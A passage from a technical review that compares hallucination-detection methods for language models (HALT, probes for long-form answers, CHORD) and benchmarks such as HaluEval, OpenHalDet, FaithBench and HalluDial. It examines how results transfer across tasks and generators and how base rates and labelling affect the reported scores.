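A recurrent network with about 5 million parameters processes this sequence in both directions. It averages the 15% of positions with the strongest activations and converts that average into a probability of hallucination. Keeping the sequence improves detection, since the best model that used only averages over the response had an F1 of 0.430, compared with 0.670 for HALT.

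Shapiro and colleagues combined existing datasets, including HaluEval and RAGTruth, into a benchmark called HUB with ten groups of tasks. They trained HALT on about 60,000 responses from four groups (chat, data-to-text, summarisation and question answering) and tested it on all ten. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hallucinated and clean responses. The text classifier learned from the same four groups but used only the words of each response.

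| Task group | HALT, Llama 3.1 8B | HALT, Qwen 2.5 7B | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic reasoning | 76.8 | 32.7 | 43.1 |
| Code generation | 47.7 | 39.7 | 46.2 |
| Commonsense reasoning | 56.7 | 41.3 | 53.4 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 72.7 | 62.9 | 54.1 |
| Symbolic reasoning | 65.4 | 49.8 | 58.6 |
| World knowledge | 76.9 | 58.5 | 52.8 |
| *Average of these six unseen groups* | 66.0 | 47.5 | 51.4 |
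| *Average of the four training groups* | 68.5 | 67.8 | 62.7 |

With Llama's probabilities, HALT did almost as well on unseen groups as on familiar ones. With Qwen's, it did equally well on familiar groups but lost 20 points on unseen ones, falling below the text classifier. The strong result on unseen groups therefore applies to one version of HALT, not to word probabilities in general.

Tuning could explain part of the contrast. Shapiro and colleagues chose the settings mainly on the Llama version, using validation data from all ten groups, and gave the Qwen version only a light search. They avoid calling the test "zero-shot" for this reason. The settings could favour the kinds of task that were supposed to be new to HALT, even though the validation and test data come from different datasets. In mathematics, for example, the validation set is TabMWP and the test sets are GSM8K, MATH and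 AQuA.

The average reported for the Llama column, 63.0, also doesn't match the column's ten scores, which average 67.0. The averages for the other two columns are correct. If the individual scores are wrong and the whole error lies in the unseen groups, the true average for those groups is about 59.

In the world-knowledge group, 80% of test responses are hallucinated, so a baseline that flags every response gets a macro-F1 of about 44. Five of the simpler methods also scored about 44, while HALT scored 76.9. On code, however, HALT scored 47.7, while simply averaging the entropy of the rejected options scored 66.7. Response length alone had an AUROC of 0.56, compared with 0.72 for HALT, so length doesn't explain HALT's overall result.

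### From short answers to long ones

Most probe studies use questions with short answers, which are easy to label. A chatbot's reply may contain dozens of claims, only some of them wrong. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to find invented names, dates and citations in such replies. Claude 4 Sonnet labelled the training data using web searches. The probe scores every token, and each name or date gets the highest score among its tokens.

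The table gives AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. The LoRA probe also trains a small addition to the generator's weights.

| Test set | In training? | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long factual answers | yes | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| TriviaQA, short answers | yes | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | no | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| MATH, worked solutions | no | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

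The probes did as well on medical answers to HealthBench prompts as on the long answers from their own training distribution. This is some of the best evidence of transfer for open queries, because the subject and prompts were new and the answers came with no source text. However, the form of the task and the labelling method stayed the same.

Obeso and colleagues also trained linear probes on either short or long answers alone, using Llama 3.1 8B. On TriviaQA, probes trained on long answers came within 0.05 AUROC of those trained on short answers. On LongFact, probes trained on short answers stayed about 0.10 AUROC behind those trained on long answers, and adding more short examples did not close the gap.

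A probe trained on short answers has to judge only one item, the answer to the question. In a long reply, it must also separate correct details from invented ones beside them. The labels may account for some of the gap, because the long-trained probes were trained on labels from the same process that produced the LongFact test labels. That process caught 80.6% of the errors in a set with planted mistakes and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

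An AUROC of 0.90 still leaves many mistakes. On LongFact, at a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of correct items, the LoRA probe caught 72% of the invented ones. At those rates, in a reply with 25 correct names and dates and five invented ones, it would flag on average 3.6 of the invented items and 2.5 of the correct ones. The method is also less suited to errors that falsely link a real person to a real work, such as the claim that Steven Spielberg directed *The Dark Knight*.

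### From one generator to another

A probe's weights are meaningful only for the generator it was trained on. In the earlier example, the hidden state (2, −1) gave a hallucination probability of 0.73. Suppose another generator stores the same information in the opposite order, as (−1, 2). The probe then computes −1.5 + 2 − 1 = −0.5, which gives a probability of 0.38, so it no longer classifies the output as a hallucination.

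Deng and colleagues demonstrated the problem in a pilot test with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Ministral 3 8B. The hidden states of all three have the same length, so a probe from one runs on another without any conversion. For each generator, the researchers trained three detectors on 20% of a mixed pool of questions and answers and tested them on the rest:

- MM, which uses the difference between the average states for true and false statements
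- SEP, which predicts semantic entropy from a hidden state
- SAPLMA, a small neural network

All three worked well on their own generator's states and fell close to chance on the other two generators'.

In a larger test on eight generators from three families, Deng and colleagues trained detectors on two families and tested them on the third. Four trained detectors, including the three from the pilot, averaged between 0.498 and 0.518. Semantic entropy, which has no trained weights that could mismatch a new generator, stayed around 0.7 on every generator.

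Deng and colleagues' own detector, CHORD, averaged 0.804. It relies on relations, such as the distance between two tokens' hidden states, rather than on the individual numbers in a state. These distances can be similar in two generators even when the numbers differ. Training repeatedly sets one generator aside and favours changes that also improve detection on it. Without this step, the average fell to 0.727.

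This test used new generators, but on benchmarks CHORD had trained on. The separate test, in which CHORD scored 0.780, used unseen benchmarks but a familiar generator. Deng and colleagues point out that they never tested a new generator on unseen benchmarks, which would be closer to the situation of a user with a new model and new queries.

Word probabilities have the same problem as hidden states. When Shapiro and colleagues applied the Llama version of HALT to Qwen's probabilities, its overall F1 fell from 0.670 to 0.540. The Qwen version's F1 fell from 0.627 to 0.51 on Llama's probabilities, about the same as the 0.507 from random guessing. Training a new version takes only minutes on one graphics processor if labelled responses are available.

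Obeso and colleagues tested their probes on text from other generators by passing the finished text through the model on which each probe had been trained. The probes lost only 0.02 to 0.04 AUROC. This seems to show the opposite, but only the text was new, and the probes still received the kind of hidden states they were trained on. HALT was scored on HUB in a similar way, with Llama or Qwen processing responses that mostly came from other models.

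Users can check a closed commercial model by running its replies through an open model that has a probe, which takes one extra pass. The signal then reflects what the open model has learned rather than the generator's uncertainty. Obeso and colleagues found that probes on larger models did better, and that every probe found errors more easily in text from smaller generators. They suggest that a large generator's text may include correct facts that a smaller model hasn't learned, which the smaller model's probe can't tell apart from inventions.

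## Why accuracy differs between grounded summaries and open user queries

HuDEx beat GPT-4o on HaluEval's summaries and lost to it on the general queries. Different base rates could produce this reversal without any change in either detector, so it doesn't show whether one task is harder apart from base rates. Several tests suggest that hallucinations are harder to detect in summaries, even though a summary comes with the text needed to check it. However, some of the detectors in those tests never compare the summary with its source.

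### Errors that a well-informed judge accepts

Li and colleagues counted the hallucinated summaries that ChatGPT failed to detect and sorted them by type of error. The table shows these counts alongside the number of summaries of each type in HaluEval.

| Type of error | In HaluEval | Missed by ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| True, but absent from the document | 2,614 | 3,106 |
| False or invented | 3,562 | 705 |
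| Contradicts the document | 3,824 | 57 |
| *All hallucinated summaries* | 10,000 | 3,868 |

These counts imply that 80% of the missed errors were true additions and fewer than 2% were contradictions, but the top row can't be right. It lists more missed summaries of one type than exist, even though the test gave ChatGPT only about half of the hallucinated summaries. Someone may have mislabelled a column, or sorted the missed summaries by a different rule from the one used to write them.

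The total is more believable. With 58.53% accuracy, ChatGPT misjudged 4,147 of 10,000 summaries. If 3,868 of those errors were missed hallucinations, the other 279 were false alarms. Assuming half of the summaries were hallucinated, ChatGPT caught about 23% of those and correctly accepted 94% of the rest. It accepted far too many hallucinated summaries, and a likely reason is that some of them added true information that wasn't in the source.

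Two parts of HaluEval's prompt for judging summaries can conflict. The first type of hallucination it lists is true content that doesn't follow from the document, such as a summary's claim that a neglected chameleon was in a Cardiff park. But the prompt also includes an instruction to use world knowledge. A judge that uses the fact that Marl Park is in Cardiff has a reason to accept that summary, which it would have a reason to flag if it only compared the two texts.

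Li and colleagues suggest that the models lack the relevant knowledge or can't connect it to the text. That explanation is plausible for false statements, but when a summary adds a true statement that isn't in the source, more knowledge could make a model more likely to miss the error.

The opposite mistake occurs on open questions, where Valjakka and colleagues' judges wrongly flagged many true additions under a faithfulness prompt. Both mistakes occur because the judge's rule doesn't match the one behind the labels. Suppose 20 of 100 summaries and 20 of 100 open answers add something true and contain no false claim. A judge that flags all false claims and only those would score 100% on the answers if the labels follow factual correctness, but 80% on the summaries if the labels follow faithfulness.

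### The same detectors on summaries and questions

OpenHalDet avoids two of the problems with HaluEval's comparison, because its errors weren't planted and its main measure, AUROC, doesn't depend on the base rate. Its four main generators (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B) produced their own outputs on 17 datasets. GPT-4o-mini labelled the outputs by comparing them with reference answers, and 16 detectors then scored the same outputs.

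Average scores for the three families of detector (black-box, gray-box and white-box) range from 0.54 to 0.61 on XSum, where the generator has to summarise a BBC article in one sentence, and from 0.62 to 0.70 on question answering. With every generator, every family scored 5 to 13 points lower on the summaries than on question answering.

"Question answering" here covers eight datasets, most of which are very different from open user queries. Two are multiple choice, and four supply a passage or other context. Only TriviaQA and TruthfulQA ask open questions without a text, and their answers are short. The table lists some of these datasets separately for Llama 3.1 8B. RAGTruth also supplies the generator with text.

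| Detector family | TriviaQA (no text) | TruthfulQA (no text) | SQuAD (passage) | RAGTruth (supplied text) | XSum (article to summarise) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Gray-box | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| White-box | 0.76 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Accuracy differs more between the two open question sets than between question answering as a whole and summarisation. Gray-box detectors, which use the generator's word probabilities, scored 25 points lower on TruthfulQA than on TriviaQA, and slightly lower on TruthfulQA than on the summaries. The pattern was similar for the larger Llama 3.3 70B, with gray-box averages of 0.77 on TriviaQA and 0.62 on TruthfulQA. Detection was also easier on SQuAD, which supplies a passage, than on TruthfulQA, which has none. The presence of a source text therefore can't explain why the summaries are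 hard.

### How low the XSum scores really are

An AUROC of 0.54 on XSum is even weaker than it looks, because Li and colleagues choose the direction of each score on the test set. A detector that would have scored 0.46 is therefore reported as 0.54, and none of their published scores is below 0.50. For Llama 3.2 3B, the XSum test has only 200 summaries, which gives a standard error of about 0.04. The average size of a normally distributed error is 0.8 times its standard error, so a detector that guesses at random would score about 0.53 on average. TruthfulQA, with 154 test items, has the same problem. On TriviaQA, which has 1,964, random guessing would score only about 0.51.

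The labels may also lower the XSum scores. The reference for each article is a one-sentence summary by BBC journalists, and Maynez and colleagues found that most of these summaries contain details the article doesn't support. GPT-4o-mini, which judged the outputs, also received the article, but its first instruction was to accept an output that agrees with the reference. A faithful output could therefore fail to match the reference because it reports a different point from the article. An output that repeats an unsupported detail from the reference could also be accepted.

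Wrong labels shrink an AUROC towards 0.5. If the two classes are equally common and a random share *e* of the labels is wrong, then

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (1 − 2*e*) × (true AUROC − 0.5)

If 20% of the labels were wrong, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.70 would score 0.62. No one has measured how many XSum labels are wrong, so the share of the gap due to label errors is unknown.

Li and colleagues trained some of the white-box detectors on 60% of each dataset and tested them on another 20%, so these results don't measure zero-shot transfer. A detector tested on XSum had already learned from labelled XSum summaries. Even so, the best of these detectors, PRISM, reached only 0.68 on Llama 3.1 8B's summaries, compared with 0.91 on the same model's trivia answers. Part of the difference may come from the amount of training data. Judging by the test set sizes, the detectors trained on about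 600 summaries and nearly 6,000 trivia answers.

### Why uncertainty says little about faithfulness

Many of OpenHalDet's detectors measure the generator's uncertainty. This makes sense for a trivia question, because the question determines what the answer has to be about.

When writing a summary, the generator chooses what to mention. Asked for one sentence about the Ebola passage, it might report the vaccine's approval in one sample and the COVID-19 trials in another. Both sentences can be faithful, but neither follows from the other, so semantic entropy puts them in separate clusters. If five samples each report a different point, the entropy is ln 5, or about 1.61, the maximum for five samples. The score reflects uncertainty about what to say, which need not depend on whether the document supports it.

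A detector can also miss unfaithful additions that come from the generator's training data. A generator that learned about the vaccine trial in Wuhan during training might add it to every summary of the passage, even though the passage doesn't mention it. The samples would agree and each word would have a high probability, so the detector would not flag the addition.

The scores for semantic entropy fit this explanation. Across the four generators, it scored 0.71 to 0.79 on TriviaQA but only 0.52 to 0.56 on XSum. The inference version of SelfCheckGPT scored higher on XSum, at 0.59 to 0.70, using the same five samples. It measures contradictions between samples, and two summaries about different points don't contradict each other, which may be why the freedom to choose a topic affects it less.

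TruthfulQA is hard for the same detectors, but for a different reason. A generator may repeat a common misconception every time it answers. Semantic entropy scored 0.54 to 0.60 on TruthfulQA.

Word probabilities are of some use for detecting hallucinations when the generator works from a text. On RAGTruth, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.74, perhaps because an invented detail is often less probable than one the text supplies. OpenHalDet leaves out detectors built to check a text against a document, such as MiniCheck. Its nearest equivalent is self-evaluation, in which the generator is given the whole task again, including the article, and grades its own summary. Self-evaluation scored 0.59 to 0.64 on XSum, but a model with 3 to 14 billion parameters grading its own work is a poor substitute for a strong independent judge.

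### Summaries chosen because they are hard

Detectors that read the document can also fail on summaries. In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2024) collected summaries by ten models from eight families, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B. They ran five popular detectors on the summaries and kept the passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After they removed noisy passages, 660 summaries remained. Eleven people, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled these summaries.

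| Detector | Balanced accuracy on FaithBench |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, prompt only | 57.7% |
| GPT-4o, prompt only | 56.3% |
| HHEM-2.1 | 55.7% |
| MiniCheck (best of three small versions) | 55.0% |
| GPT-4, prompt only | 53.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, prompt only | 44.9% |

Low scores were almost inevitable here because Bao and colleagues chose items on which detectors disagreed. If two detectors disagree on every item, exactly one is right each time, so their accuracies average 50%, however good they are on ordinary summaries. With five detectors the average isn't fixed at 50%, but at least one must be wrong on every item that splits them. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5 Turbo were among the five.

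GPT-4 Turbo and MiniCheck were not used to select the test items, but they did little better than the detectors that were. So the items were hard for other detectors of the time as well, though GPT-4 Turbo may share many weaknesses with GPT-4o. Bao and colleagues warn that the rankings may not hold for all summaries. The judges all date from 2024 or earlier, so the results don't show how a current model would score.

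Human annotators also found the items hard, and in the first round of labelling their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After discussion, their agreement on separating harmful hallucinations from acceptable text reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.679, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

The criterion lowers the scores of strict judges further because it counts "benign" hallucinations, which are unsupported but true or sensible, as clean. Averaged over the ten generators, about 67% of the summaries count as hallucinated, 10% contain only benign additions and 23% are fully consistent with the passage. A judge that flagged exactly those summaries that aren't fully consistent with the passage would catch every hallucinated one but clear only 70% of those counted as clean, for a balanced accuracy of 85%.

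That limit is far above 58%, so the criterion explains only part of the failure. Its effect also depends on which model wrote the summaries. About 21% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries had a benign addition as their worst fault, compared with about 5% of Phi-3-mini's. A benchmark with more summaries by models like Claude would lower strict judges' accuracy more.

### Planted and spontaneous errors

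ChatGPT was told to write the errors in HaluEval's summaries, but it made the errors in the general responses without being told to. *HalluDial* includes both kinds of error in one task, dialogue based on a supplied piece of knowledge, so they can be compared there.

For the spontaneous part, five models continued conversations from FaithDial and were instructed to stay within the supplied knowledge. GPT-4 labelled 24% of their 91,785 replies as containing hallucinations. For the planted part, GPT-4 wrote two hallucinated replies to each turn, one that contradicts the knowledge and one that adds something unverifiable. FaithDial's correct replies are the clean items, so two thirds of the replies in this part are hallucinated.

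| Detector | Spontaneous: accuracy | Spontaneous: balanced accuracy | Planted: accuracy | Planted: balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Always "no hallucination"* | about 76% | 50% | about 33% | 50% |
| GPT-4 (January 2024) | 82.4% | 69.8% | 81.3% | 84.1% |
| GPT-4o | 81.2% | 68.8% | 79.8% | 81.8% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 82.2% | 66.5% | 75.2% | 81.0% |
| HalluJudge | 79.4% | 58.3% | 98.3% | 98.6% |
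| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.2% | 54.8% | 67.6% | 73.9% |
| Llama 2 70B | 58.0% | 56.7% | 63.8% | 53.6% |

GPT-4o's accuracy is slightly higher on spontaneous errors than on planted ones, but its balanced accuracy is 13 points lower. Solving for the two underlying rates shows that it caught about 76% of the planted errors and cleared 88% of the clean replies in that set, compared with 45% and 92% for spontaneous errors. Because most spontaneous replies are clean, the missed errors have little effect on its accuracy. Models near chance, such as Llama 2 70B, show no such advantage on planted errors.

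HalluDial introduces HalluJudge, a Llama 2 7B model trained on part of the same dataset, including spontaneous errors. By the same calculation, HalluJudge caught about 98% of the planted errors and 18% of the spontaneous ones. The style shortcut probably explains much of this gap, because people wrote the clean replies and GPT-4 wrote the false ones in the planted part, while the same models wrote both in the spontaneous part.

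Planted errors may also be more obvious. The instruction for writing them includes a passage about the end of restrictions on commercial internet traffic in 1995. According to the example false reply, the internet had no such restrictions in the early 1980s.

The labels could also account for some of the gap. GPT-4 was given a correct reply and three worked examples when it labelled the spontaneous replies. When the same version of GPT-4 judged the replies without that help, it caught only about 37% of the errors it had marked. Some of the original labels may be wrong, or the errors may be hard to see without a correct reply. The labels in the planted part are less doubtful because GPT-4 deliberately wrote the false replies.

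The prompted Qwen3-32B in *HalluPeer* did better on reviewers' genuine mistakes than on planted errors, so planted errors are not always easier to detect. Which kind is easier depends on how the errors were planted and how thoroughly the real ones were searched for.

If HalluDial's pattern holds for HaluEval, GPT-4o would catch a smaller share of the errors on general queries than in summaries, but its accuracy would be nearly the same because fewer of the general responses contain errors. Suppose GPT-4o catches 76% of the errors in HaluEval's summaries and correctly passes 88% of the clean summaries, as it did with HalluDial's planted errors. Half of the summaries contain errors, so its accuracy would be 82%. Suppose also that it catches 45% of the errors on general queries and passes 92% of the clean responses, as it did in the spontaneous part of HalluDial. Errors occur in 19.54% of these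 responses, so its accuracy would be 83%. Judged by accuracy alone, the two tasks would seem about equally hard, although the detector would miss 24% of the errors in summaries and 55% of those on general queries.

GPT-4o actually scored 61.9% and 78.0% in the HuDEx tests, so these rates don't describe its performance there. It probably missed many more of the planted errors in the summaries.

HalluDial also tests HalluJudge on HaluEval's three task sets, in which all the errors are planted and half the items are hallucinated. HalluJudge scored 82.6% on dialogue, 71.3% on questions and 59.5% on summaries. GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores followed the same order, at 76.3%, 74.5% and 58.5%. So HaluEval's summaries are harder than its questions and dialogues even when the base rate and the kind of error are the same. This finding doesn't extend to the general queries. The length shortcut may also have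 made the questions easier for HalluJudge.

### What real user queries can tell

The queries in *HaluEval-Wild* come from real conversations, unlike the general queries in HaluEval. But HaluEval-Wild measures how often models hallucinate, not how well detectors find the hallucinations.

The researchers first trained a classifier to pick out difficult queries from ShareGPT. GPT-4 sorted 6,505 of these into five types, and people checked them until each type had 100. The types differ a good deal in what a wrong answer looks like:

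- requests for information outside the training data, such as current events
- difficult reasoning, mathematics or programming
- requests for illegal, offensive or biased material
- requests for images, sound or video
- queries that are confused or rest on a false statement

GPT-4 wrote a reference answer to each query using five passages from a web search, and judged other models' answers against it. GPT-4 Turbo hallucinated in 18.6% of its answers, ranging from 9% for images and sound to 33% for difficult reasoning. Alpaca hallucinated in 99.2%, but only because the researchers had kept the queries on which it failed.

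These rates depend on the accuracy of the detector, GPT-4 with a reference, but the researchers report no comparison of its labels with human labels. For example, if the detector caught 70% of hallucinations and wrongly flagged 10% of clean answers, GPT-4 Turbo's measured rate of 18.6% would correspond to a true rate of about 14%.

To turn this into a test of detection, people would have to label the models' answers, and the detectors would have to judge those answers without the reference. The results should be reported separately for each type of query, because a detector that can find one kind of failure, such as a missing image, may be unable to find another, such as a wrong sum. A single score for "open user queries" would depend mainly on the mix of query types in the test.

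### Four confounds and a comparison without them

HaluEval's summaries and general queries differ in four ways besides the task. Length needs particular care because it affects both the evidence and the output. In HalluMix, for example, detectors that check one sentence at a time flagged almost every long summary as hallucinated.

| Confound | HaluEval summaries | HaluEval general queries | How to remove it |
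|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | about 50% hallucinated | 19.54% hallucinated | Report recall on hallucinated and clean outputs separately, or balanced accuracy. |
| Origin of errors | ChatGPT planted them, and the clean summaries come from another source | ChatGPT made them unprompted and also wrote the clean responses | Have the same generators do both tasks, with no instruction to make errors. |
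| Criterion | false, contradicted or merely absent from the document | false, unverifiable or irrelevant | Label every claim for both support and truth. |
| Length | a news article to read and a short output | no article, and outputs of many kinds | Compare outputs with similar numbers of claims, and group source texts by length. |

One experiment could apply all four remedies. Several generators would summarise a set of articles and also answer open questions on the same subjects without access to the articles. People would mark each claim in both kinds of output as supported or unsupported by the article, and as true or false after a search. Each detector would judge every output twice, once with the article and once without it.

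If a detector given the article were equally accurate on summaries and answers of the same length, the form of the output would matter little. The drop in accuracy without the article would measure how much the detector depends on supplied evidence. Scoring its verdicts against both sets of labels would show whether it applies the rule in its prompt or relies on its own knowledge.

The test would have to be fairly large. If a detector catches about 70% of the errors in each task, researchers would need roughly 670 hallucinated outputs per task for a five-point difference in recall to reach twice its standard error. If 20% of open answers contain hallucinations, they would have to label about 3,400 to find that many. Questions written to match a set of articles would also be tidier than real users' questions, so the researchers would need a second set of answers to queries from real conversations.
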